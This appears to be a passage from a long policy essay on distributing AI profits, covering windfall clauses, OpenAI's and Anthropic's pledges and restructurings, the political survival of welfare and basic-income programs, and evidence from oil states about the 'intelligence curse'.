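| 0–0.1 | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1 | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10 | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10 | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The rates work like income tax brackets, so a company always keeps at least half of an extra dollar. If its profit *p* is between 1 and 10 percent of gross world product *G*, it owes

$$T = 0.01\,(0.01G - 0.001G) + 0.20\,(p - 0.01G)$$

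A company with $3 trillion in annual profit would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $360 billion on the remaining $1.8 trillion. The total is about $371 billion, or 12 percent of its profit.

Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, that would be about $45 each, less than two days of premiums for the laid-off woman's old health plan. Divided among the poorest billion, it would be about $1 a day each, more than the $0.75 a day that GiveDirectly pays adults in its long-term Kenyan trial. A windfall clause could do a lot to reduce global poverty, but it would not replace wages in rich countries.

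In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned enough to owe anything under this schedule. Some technology companies have since passed the lowest threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned nearly $160 billion before tax in 2025, on which it would owe about $400 million. The 20 percent rate would start at more than seven times that profit. Companies that mainly sell AI models are far below the lowest threshold. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Even with no costs, a full year at that pace would bring its profit to only about a quarter of that threshold.

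The schedule also depends on one company capturing most of the gains. If ten companies earned $300 billion each, they would owe $18 billion between them, compared with $371 billion from a single company with the same total profit. AI could displace just as many workers in either case.

### Why a company might sign

Signing a windfall clause costs a company little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, when they expected gross world product to be $268 trillion. Under the clause, it would owe $488 billion a year. They discounted each payment by 10 percent for every year of waiting, because investors care less about distant costs. The expected cost of the promise in 2019 was $649 million, about 60 percent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year.

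The result depends heavily on the odds. If the same payments had a 20 percent chance and began in ten years, the cost by the same method would be about $340 billion. Investors already value the leading AI companies on the expectation of very large profits, so signing may no longer be cheap. O’Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved.

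In return, a company might win over customers, attract researchers who care about its effect on society, and avoid harsher treatment by governments. In 1946 Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which had made huge profits selling uranium for the atomic bomb, feared criticism and nationalization. It offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a large check for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

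A windfall clause might also make competition between AI companies safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modeled a race between companies under pressure to deploy powerful AI before it is safe. If the winner has to share part of its profits, each company has less reason to neglect safety. In their model, companies benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions, and more often when the race is more dangerous. This result depends on companies believing that the others would pay.

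### Could a court enforce it?

American courts usually don't enforce a bare promise to make a gift, but they are more willing to enforce promises to charities. Some states, including California and New York, require that someone has already acted on the promise, for example by setting up an organization to receive the money. A company can also make the promise an ordinary contract by giving the recipient duties in return, such as running programs and publicizing the donations.

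Shareholders might object that directors who give away $371 billion are neglecting the company's interests. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, allows "reasonable" gifts. Its courts have used the federal limit on tax-deductible donations as a guide. That limit is 10 percent of a company's taxable income, and the payment in the example would exceed it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day it was signed. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, yet options like these are plainly legal.

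The comparison is reasonable, but no court has applied it to a donation of this size. Shareholders would probably have to sue within three years of the signing, because Delaware courts don't treat each later payment under a contract as a new wrong. So the deadline would probably pass long before any large payment was due.

It is less clear who would sue a company that refused to pay. If the company had made its promise to everybody, millions of people would each have a tiny claim and little reason to hire a lawyer. A single organization named in the contract would have a claim and a strong reason to pursue it, but it would face one of the richest companies in history, which could spend tens of billions on lawyers every year and still save money if it won. When a court enforces a promise only because others relied on it, the court may also limit the award "as justice requires", so a company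 might break its promise and hope to pay less.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the company to pay the recipient's legal fees. They would also consider giving the recipient shares in the company, and access to any AI that would help the company in court. They accept that a contract is worth little if the company becomes powerful enough to defy the courts.

### Ways around the promise

A company could not escape the clause by keeping its profits, because the clause counts profits whether or not they are paid out. Paying shareholders first would not work either, since Delaware law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's debts, including what it owes under the clause. Moving profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country would also fail if the contract covers the whole group's worldwide profits. A contract covers a company's foreign profits better than many national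 taxes do, but a court order is hard to enforce if the company's assets are in a country whose courts don't recognize it.

A company could try to avoid the payment by selling its AI business to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the sale price would count as profit, so a sale at full value would also trigger the payment. But this is true only if the price is very high, and a company that sold the business early for $100 billion would owe nothing. A company could also split into ten companies with the same shareholders, which would cut the payment from $371 billion to $18 billion. A careful contract would bind buyers and spun-off companies, but it could not bind employees who leave to start a rival, as OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

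Spending is the hardest to police because most of it is legitimate. A company that puts all its revenue into research and computing reports no profit. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic has committed to roughly $900 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. A company growing this way could be hugely valuable for many years before it owed anything under a windfall clause.

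O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider basing payments on a company's market value, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year without profits, but it could pay in shares instead of cash.

### Who would hand out the money

The 2020 proposal outlines three possible distributors of the money. In the first, experts from several countries would fund the projects that improve well-being most per dollar. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would pay teams to use AI for shared goals such as better health, with an oversight body dividing the money among them.

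Experts could probably do more good per dollar. GiveWell, which compares charities, has found some health programs, such as malaria prevention, more cost-effective than giving people cash. A trust would have more legitimacy, because everyone would have a legal claim on it and could hold its managers to account. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has been developing a plan for such a Windfall Trust. Everyone born on earth would be entitled to a share, and the initial funding would come from a small part of the wealth from AI.

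None of these designs gives priority to people who lose their jobs to AI, although O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that a clause could work as "unemployability insurance". A distributor's income, like a state AI fund's, would also rise and fall with one industry.

### OpenAI's profit cap

Investors may prefer a company that has not promised away its largest profits, a concern that OpenAI's history supports. To address it, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on profits, but they say a clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

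OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. It capped investors' returns, limiting the first investors to 100 times what they had put in, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. This was stricter than a windfall clause, which would leave the company at least half of any extra profit.

OpenAI then needed far more capital. According to The Decoder, Microsoft invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onward and reportedly had a claim to about 49 percent of the profits. OpenAI first planned to separate the business completely from the nonprofit, but in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the reorganization would allow the company to raise the money it needed.

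On October 28, 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a social good, and the caps ended. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of the company. It will get more if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Microsoft received 27 percent, worth around $135 billion (Fortune, 2025).

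Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $50 billion, with their returns capped at an average of 20 times their money, or $1 trillion in total. The table leaves out the extra shares the foundation would receive at the milestone.

| Total the company ever pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
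|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion. It is much worse in the extreme case the cap was meant for, though a capped OpenAI might never have raised enough money to make profits that large.

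OpenAI could remove the cap because the parties to it agreed, and no outside recipient had a contractual right to the profits above the cap. The attorneys general of two states negotiated over the change on the public's behalf. A windfall clause with an independent recipient would be harder to cancel, although the recipient might give up its claim for a smaller but certain sum.

### Pledges in 2026

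No leading AI company has signed a windfall clause, but some have promised shares. Google made a similar promise before it went public in 2004, when it said it would devote about 1 percent of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and it followed through the next year.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent that the company's value rose above a baseline, which Anthropic did not disclose, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). If the baseline were $1 trillion and the company's value reached $1.5 trillion, the fund's stake could grow from $50 billion to $105 billion, a gain equal to 11 percent of the increase in the company's value. The plan is close to the version of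 the clause based on market value and shares, but it would start to pay much earlier and the board's additions would be optional.

The initial 5 percent was worth about $50 billion at Anthropic's last private share price. Zinner reports that the shares began trading in November and closed at $88.91 on November 20. At that price, the 5 percent would be worth about $75 billion. If the fund spent 5 percent of that each year, it could pay every American $11 annually.

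Anthropic would own the fund entirely, through a limited liability company. The fund could then pay individuals such as displaced workers directly, which is harder for a charity to do. But Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) explain in *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* that private foundations must distribute at least 5 percent of their endowment a year, while a limited liability company has no such duty and discloses less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told them that the announcement was more an intention than an act. No outside organization would have a right to the money, so nobody could sue if Anthropic changed its mind.

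Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their own shares. They held about 1.69 billion shares in total before the offering, so their pledges were worth about $120 billion at the price on November 20. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, Sataua reports. The founders could give away almost all their stock without losing influence, because a special share gives them 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, though a separate trust elects most of the board.

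Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, whose followers often support work on global health and AI safety, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Much of the founders' money may therefore go to those causes, which could save many lives but would not help an American who lost her job at 40. Pillai (2026) reports in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has promised shares for American children.

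| Commitment | When it pays | Share | Who could insist on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (proposal) | Profit above 0.1% of gross world product | 1–50% of the profit in each bracket | The recipient named in the contract |
| OpenAI's cap, 2019–2025 | After investors reach their caps | Everything above the caps | The nonprofit, which agreed to end it |
| OpenAI Foundation | When it sells shares or receives dividends | About 26% of the shares in October 2025 | The foundation, as owner |
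| Anthropic's fund | When Anthropic chooses | 5% of the shares, possibly more | Anthropic itself |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | When each founder chooses | 80% of their shares | Nobody |

### A clause or a tax

*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the windfall clause as a middle way between voluntary giving and taxation. Like a tax, it sets rates in advance, but only companies that choose to sign have to pay. A tax would also reach a company that refused to sign, which could be the one that earned the windfall. The tax on rents that Korinek and Lockwood favor would apply to any profit above the return investors need, instead of starting at profits of $120 billion.

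A tax and a windfall clause also differ in who makes the decisions. Voters can replace a government that sets a tax badly or wastes the revenue. Under a clause, the company and the recipient agree on the rates, and the recipient's managers spend the money. The two parties can later change the terms without asking anyone else. A new legislative majority can cut or repeal a tax more easily than it can cancel a private contract. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that democratic institutions are often more legitimate, and tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause if governments ever agree on one.

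They think the clause's main advantage over a tax is that it can reach across borders. An American tax on AI profits would probably not help someone in Kenya who lost work to American software, but a global clause could. The company's home country would still bear part of the cost if it let the company deduct the donation from its taxable profit.

A company might also use its clause to argue against proposed taxes or safety rules. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize this risk but think it is worth taking. They also concede that a clause shares money but not control of AI, which a sovereign wealth fund with voting shares could share. And a clause could not stop the company's home government from taxing the windfall before any of it went abroad.

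## Which of these arrangements would last politically

OpenAI's profit cap lasted six years, until the parties to it agreed to end it. A public program lasts until the politicians who want to end it have the votes. The woman laid off at 40 would need support from the summer of 2027 until 2048, a period that includes five presidential and ten congressional elections.

Some programs stop unless lawmakers renew them, while others continue until lawmakers repeal them. If the chance that a program ends in any one year is *p*, the chance that it still exists after *n* years is

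$$S = (1-p)^{n}$$

If a payment needs a new vote every year and has a 90 percent chance of winning each vote, it has an 11 percent chance of lasting 21 years. If it instead continues automatically, and opponents have a 2 percent chance of repealing it each year, it has a 65 percent chance of lasting that long. Real odds change over time as a payment gains supporters or opponents, but a benefit that needs a yearly vote has to be extremely popular to last as long as an ordinary one that continues automatically.

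### People defend what they already have

The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996), argued that the politics of cutting social programs differs from the politics of creating them. Once a program exists, its recipients have something to lose. Suppose it pays 400,000 people $5,000 a year and costs each of 100 million taxpayers $20. Few taxpayers will change their vote to save $20, but many recipients will change theirs to keep $5,000. Politicians who want to cut such a program therefore try to avoid blame and prefer changes that are slow or hard to notice.

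A government can erode a benefit without cutting anyone's check, as Britain did with its basic pension. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government stopped raising the pension in line with wages and linked it to prices instead. Over the next three decades it fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. Iranian governments let inflation erode their cash payment much faster.

Pierson's argument explains why many programs survive governments that oppose them. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but fell one Senate vote short of repealing much of the Affordable Care Act, which had extended health insurance to millions of people. The argument is less good at explaining which programs get cut. Alaska's dividend has more than 600,000 recipients in a state of about 740,000 people, and in 1999 about 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend part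 of the fund's earnings on government. The governor and legislature have cut the dividend anyway since 2016, because the same voters also want the state to fund schools and don't want an income tax.

### Programs for everyone and programs for the poor

In 1998 the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme claimed that countries which aim their benefits most narrowly at the poor reduce poverty and inequality least. They called this the paradox of redistribution. A targeted program does more for the poor per dollar, so the claim depends on the size of the budget. If transfers cost a share *T* of national income, the poorest fifth receive a share *σ* of them and pay a share *φ* of the taxes that fund them, then the poorest fifth gain

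$$\text{net gain} = T\,(\sigma - \varphi)$$

Suppose the poorest fifth pay 5 percent of the taxes. A targeted program that costs 6 percent of national income and gives them half the money leaves them better off by 2.7 percent of national income. A flat payment to everybody gives them only a fifth of the money, so it has to cost 18 percent of national income to help them as much. Korpi and Palme thought voters would pay for the larger program. The Economic History Society's *The Paradox of Redistribution in time* explains their reasoning that targeting makes the poor and the middle class compete for money, while universal programs give both groups the same interest.

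In *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited*, Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist (2013) tested Korpi and Palme's claim with more countries and several data sources, and found that the relationship between targeting and redistribution had become very weak. If anything, countries that targeted more also redistributed more, especially when they spent a lot. Jacques and Noël (2018) replied that Korpi and Palme had been right but had measured universality badly, because their measure was based on how much of the money reached each income group, which depends on how unequal incomes are to begin with. Using indicators of program design, such as the share of spending that is means-tested, Jacques and Noël found that more universal welfare states do spend and redistribute more.

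The disagreement is partly about how a program's design affects incomes. *Twenty years after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"*, a review of the research, breaks the claim into seven linked assumptions, some of which can hold in a country where others fail. For example, the middle class may like a universal program and still refuse to pay more tax for it. Many of the most redistributive countries combine universal coverage with extra money for people on low incomes, as Denmark does with its flat pension and income-tested supplement.

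Americans have had the same argument about Social Security. Wilbur Cohen, who helped design the program, called its appeal to the middle class part of its "political sagacity". The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank that quotes him, answers that voters have supported generous help for the elderly poor throughout the program's history. That may be true, but few people expect the elderly to work. The argument is weaker for working-age adults, who would be the main recipients of a negative income tax.

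### An earned right

Contributions might also protect a program because people believe they have paid for it. In the summer of 1941 Luther Gulick, a public administration expert working on a tax study at the Treasury, told President Franklin Roosevelt that it had been a mistake to fund Social Security from payroll taxes. He wanted to discuss abandoning them if another depression came. The Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re* reproduces his note of the conversation. Roosevelt agreed about the economics but said the taxes were "politics all the way through". He said they gave contributors "a legal, moral, and political right" to their benefits, and that with them in place "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

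The U.S. Supreme Court later ruled that paying Social Security taxes does not give workers a contractual right to benefits. Ephram Nestor had paid the taxes for years and was drawing a pension when the government deported him in 1956 for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. His payments stopped under a 1954 law that ended the pensions of people deported on such grounds. The Court upheld this by five votes to four in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Justice Harlan wrote that Social Security differs from an annuity because the benefit depends on a worker's earnings record, not on a contract or the amount of tax paid. He also cited a clause in the original 1935 act that lets Congress change or repeal any part of it. Under the ruling, the Constitution forbids only cuts that are completely arbitrary.

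The ruling got little press attention, and most Americans went on believing that they owned their benefits. Workers therefore kept the moral and political right to a pension that Roosevelt had wanted them to have, though not the legal right. Congress can cut pensions, but it does so cautiously. In 1983 it voted to raise the full pension age from 65 to 67, but the change affected nobody who turned 62 before 2000.

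The 1935 act that established Social Security also created federal aid for poor children, mostly in families without a working father. Congress funded this aid from general taxes and limited it to people in need. In 1996 Congress replaced the program with fixed grants to the states, which have since lost about half their value to inflation. Social Security, meanwhile, has grown enormously since 1935. Contributions are not the only difference between the two programs, since Social Security served retired workers of all classes and the aid program served mainly single mothers, many of them black, whom politicians accused of avoiding work. Still, the comparison supports Roosevelt's view that contributions help protect a program politically.

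Senate rules also protect Social Security. A budget procedure called reconciliation lets some bills pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but the law bars Congress from using it to change Social Security pensions. In 2025, Republicans used reconciliation to pass work requirements for Medicaid and SNAP, with the vice president breaking a tie. Congress could change a negative income tax or a basic income the same way unless it gave them similar protection.

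New Zealand's residence-based pension shows that a program can last without requiring contributions. Governments used a surcharge to take back part of the pension from better-off recipients, but voters resented it so much that it ended in 1998. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and most other people hope to receive a pension one day, which may matter more to the program's survival than how it is funded.

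An earned right also protects only those who have earned it. If young people never find steady work, fewer of them will earn that right, and they may not see why they should pay to protect the pensions of people who did. Gulick's economic objection would also apply again if wages fell.

### Programs that ended, and programs that never began

President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan of 1969 would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no income, about 40 percent of the poverty line. The family could keep its first $720 of earnings. After that, the payment fell by 50 cents for each additional dollar earned, reaching zero at $3,920. The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155. It failed in the Senate, where conservatives thought it would discourage work and some liberals thought it was too small. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which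 represented people on welfare, demanded $5,500 and campaigned against the plan. Many southern employers also feared losing low-wage workers.

When Congress finally dropped the plan in 1972, it kept the part for people who were old, blind or disabled. This became Supplemental Security Income, a guaranteed income that still supports more than 7 million people. The two parts worked in much the same way and came before the same senators, but the one that survived was for people whom nobody expected to work.

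The expanded Child Tax Credit of 2021 is a harder case for the theory that wide coverage protects a program. From July to December 2021, the government sent families up to $300 a month for each young child and $250 for each older one. The payments ended even though they reached the families of about 61 million children, including parents with no earnings, whom the ordinary credit leaves out. The child poverty rate fell to 5.2 percent in 2021 and rose to 12.4 percent in 2022, after the payments and other pandemic aid had ended.

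Congress had written the 2021 expansion of the child tax credit to last one year, so it expired without a repeal. The House passed an extension, but Democrats needed all 50 of their senators to get it through the Senate, and in December 2021 Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused. He wanted the credit to require parents to work. Pierson argues that recipients defend a benefit they have come to rely on, but six monthly payments were too few for families to develop that reliance and organize, and many probably thought of the payments as pandemic relief. Congress later raised the ordinary credit to $2,200 per child, but a parent without earnings still gets none of it.

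Ontario's basic income pilot shows how quickly a new government can end a payment with few recipients. In 2017 a Liberal government offered 4,000 people on low incomes up to C$16,989 a year for a single person, less half of what they earned. The payments were supposed to last three years. During the 2018 election campaign the Progressive Conservatives said they would let the pilot finish. They won in June, announced its cancellation in July and stopped the payments in March 2019. Some recipients had enrolled in college or signed leases because they expected three years of payments. They sued, and the courts have allowed a class action for breach of contract, a claim that Nestor could not make because Social Security is not a contract. A win would compensate them for the lost payments but would not restore the program.

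Voters have also rejected basic income before anyone received it. In June 2016, 76.9 percent of Swiss voters turned down a constitutional amendment that would have introduced one. The text left the amount to parliament, but campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month per adult, and opponents could attack its cost. In October 2025, about 63 percent of Hamburg voters rejected a much smaller proposal, a three-year trial for 2,000 residents that would have cost about €50 million. On the same day the city's voters approved a stricter climate target, so they were not simply against spending or change.

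In the United States, opponents have tried to stop guaranteed income at the pilot stage. Arkansas banned cities and counties from running such programs in 2023, and Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota did the same in 2024. The Texas Supreme Court blocked payments of $500 a month that Harris County, which includes Houston, had planned for about 1,900 families. State bans are easy to pass because almost nobody loses money. The pilots have paid only tens of thousands of people, while Social Security pays about 70 million.

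### What people tell pollsters

In a 2020 Pew Research Center poll, 45 percent of Americans favored a federal payment of $1,000 a month to every adult citizen, and 54 percent opposed it. About two-thirds of adults under 30 supported the payment, while nearly three-quarters of people over 65 opposed it. Older people already receive Social Security for life, and some may see a basic income as competing for the same money.

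Survey answers change only a little with the reason given for the payment. In a 2018 Gallup survey for Northeastern University, 48 percent supported a basic income as a way to help people who lose their jobs to AI. Eight in ten of them wanted the companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half were willing to pay more themselves. That favors dividends from AI companies, at least as a slogan. Support for a payment is also weak evidence of support for the taxes that most of the larger plans would need.

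These polls are old, and opinion about AI has moved since. In the 2026 poll that Liam Byrne cites, most Britons expected the rich and large companies to gain most from AI. People who expect an unfair result may want the government to act, but they could want jobs, regulation or a ban just as easily as cash payments. The Swiss and Hamburg votes are better evidence than surveys because voters knew the result would count, but neither electorate was facing mass unemployment.

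### If nobody needs the workers

All this evidence comes from countries that needed most of their people to work. On a more pessimistic view, workers won the welfare state because they were useful and would lose it if they stopped being useful. Employers need workers who are healthy and can read. Governments need them to pay taxes and serve in armies. Workers can also strike, and the threat of a strike helped them win the right to vote and welfare benefits.

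Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that economists have described in countries rich in oil or minerals. In their account, powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money as taxpayers, employees and customers, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If AI does the work, governments will collect their money from AI companies and a few other large firms, and they will gain little by paying for schools or supporting the unemployed. A country that paid for these anyway would fall behind rivals that spent the money on more computing. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil.

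They think AI could be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to educate their people for the time after it. An oil state also still needs human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. They propose spreading AI tools that make individuals more productive, strengthening democratic institutions before jobs disappear, and protecting against catastrophes that would give governments an excuse to centralize power. They don't rely on basic income, because it would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

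### The evidence from oil states

Oil states differ too much for a simple version of the argument to be right. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, because the president's circle kept the money.

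Eibl and Hertog trace the difference to fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, left-wing rebels in Oman tried to overthrow the government, and the rulers built schools and clinics to win people away from them. Their reasoning can be put as a comparison. Let *R* be the ruler's income from oil, *W* the cost of a welfare program, and *q₀* and *q₁* the ruler's chances of staying in power without it and with it. A selfish ruler pays for welfare if

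$$q_1\,(R-W) > q_0\,R$$

Suppose oil brings in $10 billion, and spending $2 billion of it on welfare raises the ruler's chance of survival from 60 to 90 percent. The ruler can expect to keep $7.2 billion with welfare and $6 billion without it, so welfare is the better choice. A ruler with only $4 billion in oil revenue could expect to keep $1.8 billion with welfare and $2.4 billion without it, and would rather use force. This fits the finding that such threats improve welfare in oil-rich countries but have little or no effect in others.

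To test the argument on more countries, Eibl and Hertog compared oil states that faced an organized movement to take over the central government with a weighted average of oil states that did not. Over the following 15 years, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states, and health and education became less unequal. Separatist movements did not have this effect. Rulers also increased repression in the same years, so welfare did not replace it.

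Omanis kept their schools and hospitals long after the rebels had disappeared, which supports Pierson's view that programs are hard to withdraw. But the ruler provided them only after he became afraid, and Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap autonomous weapons to remove that fear. In the example, if AI policing gave the ruler a 90 percent chance of survival without welfare and 95 percent with it, the ruler could expect $9 billion without welfare and $7.6 billion with it, and would stop paying for it.

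Countries whose oil is running down offer another test of the idea, because their rulers need their people again. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production peaked between 1960 and 2019. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a standard 0-to-1 democracy index had risen by an average of 0.09 relative to the general trend among oil producers. The rise was 0.13 in countries whose production peaked after 1980. In the decade after the peak, government revenue fell by about 10 percent of GDP, protests became more common and elections became more competitive. These countries still remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

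Some researchers dispute that oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods instead of comparing different ones, and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that this might be true before the 1970s but not since about 1980. In between, many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to collect the profits themselves. Ross (2015), reviewing hundreds of studies, considers it well established that petroleum helps authoritarian governments stay in power.

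Oil began to harm democracy when the money started to go directly to the state, and public ownership of AI could carry the same risk. A government that owned half of its AI companies, as the Sanders bill proposes, would have a large income that did not depend on taxpayers' consent. Norway has such an income and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, but it had been a stable democracy with capable officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine accept that countries that were already fairly democratic mostly escaped the damage, but they worry that fewer countries now start from such a strong position.

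Most of the evidence for the resource curse is about dictatorships that lasted longer than they otherwise would have. It is much less informative about whether an established democracy with oil money, or AI money, would stop holding elections that matter. If it kept holding them, people without jobs would be a very large group of voters. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks it fairly likely that such voters would tax the owners of AI heavily. Americans tolerate great fortunes partly because they think the economy needs investors and entrepreneurs, and they may be less patient with rich people who no longer contribute anything.

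A modest tax would be enough to stop wealth from concentrating further. Suppose the economy grows by 8 percent a year and a fortune by 10 percent. After 50 years, the fortune is 2.5 times as large relative to the economy as it was at the start. If a yearly wealth tax cuts the fortune's growth to 7 percent, its size relative to the economy instead falls to 63 percent of what it was. Alexander admits that campaigners for wealth taxes have been losing. He would put more effort into keeping governments democratic and making sure that AI systems obey the elected government when it conflicts with the company that built them.

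### Control over capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares plans by how much control they give people over the machines that would produce most income after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here includes robots that can do physical work. Relying on voluntary gifts from the rich would give people the least control, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes it. A basic income gives people more control, but only through voting for politicians who tax and regulate the owners. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder, and the state still receives dividends if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens those votes and dividends directly.

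The worry that a basic income would not last politically is serious, but it may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work employers do not value highly, mainly old people, but also disabled and destitute people. These payments last because wealthy people make one another pay the taxes that fund them. If one evades taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make that person pay, and each expects the same treatment. In principle, this could continue after most people have stopped working.

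The comparison with pensioners is only partly convincing. Workers support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and most of today's pensioners paid in for decades. Owners of robots would have no such reason to pay people who had never worked and whose position they would never share. People who could not work enough to earn a pension get Supplemental Security Income, which has lasted half a century, but its terms are harsh. It still excludes a single person with more than $2,000 in savings, a limit Congress last raised in 1989. The experience of disabled Americans suggests that support would continue but might be small and come with many conditions.

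Trammell and Ho also consider a far stronger form of control, in which each citizen would own particular pieces of equipment and could switch them off or even destroy them, much as workers withhold their labor in a strike. They concede that this sounds cartoonish and would be dangerous if done badly, since a blackmailer or hacker could use the same switches. They include it mainly to show what control would mean if shares and votes were no longer enough.

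A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out capital instead. People may save too little because they are used to always being able to earn. Spreading ownership may protect everybody from a few very powerful owners, so each person's share also benefits other people. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers and can vote their shares together.

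Assets that people own are safer than benefits the government promises, but governments have sometimes taken them. Argentina nationalized its private pension accounts in 2008, when they held more than $20 billion, and Hungary pressed nearly all of its three million savers to hand theirs to the state in 2010 and 2011. In the United States, the Constitution would require compensation for such a seizure. Owners can also spend the money. During the pandemic, Chile's congress let people withdraw a tenth of their pension savings three times, and they took out roughly $50 billion. Trammell and Ho note that a government could restrict sales, but Chile already restricted withdrawals, and voters demanded an exception.

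Future account holders have the least protection. Britain's Child Trust Funds gave every child born from September 2002 an account with at least £250 from the government. A new coalition government closed the scheme to children born after January 2, 2011. The roughly six million children who already had accounts kept them, and the ones who missed out were not yet born when ministers made the decision. Trump Accounts have the same weakness, since the government will make deposits only for children born through 2028.

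A public fund is easier to raid, because no individual owns a part of it. Ireland set up a reserve in 2001 to help pay pensions from 2025 onward. After the financial crisis, the government changed the law and put about €20 billion from the reserve into failing banks. Paying everybody a yearly dividend would give people a reason to watch the fund, although in Alaska that protected the principal much better than the payments.

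### Six arrangements compared

AI profits could disappoint if AI does less than investors hope, or if competition passes the gains on to customers while workers still lose their jobs. The table describes American procedures, and where these two cases differ, its last column covers both.

| Arrangement | Who can end it | By what procedure | Who would defend it | If AI profits disappoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
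| Negative income tax | Congress and the president | A budget law with a simple majority, or no increase while prices rise | People on low incomes, who vote less than others; more of the middle class if many lose jobs | Costs fall if people keep their jobs; if not, the income tax has to cover more claims |
| Universal basic income | Congress and the president | The same | Nearly everyone gets it, but people who pay more in tax than they receive may want it smaller | Continues if broad taxes fund it, shrinks if AI taxes do |
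| Contributory insurance | Congress and the president | A law that in practice needs 60 senators, or inaction when the trust fund runs out | Pensioners and workers who have paid in | Does well if wages hold up, badly if jobs disappear anyway |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Lawmakers, who can stop payouts more easily than spend the principal | A yearly budget vote for payouts; a new law for the principal, or an amendment where a constitution protects it | Recipients, if it pays cash; few people, if the money goes into the general budget | Payouts fall, less so if the fund holds other industries too |
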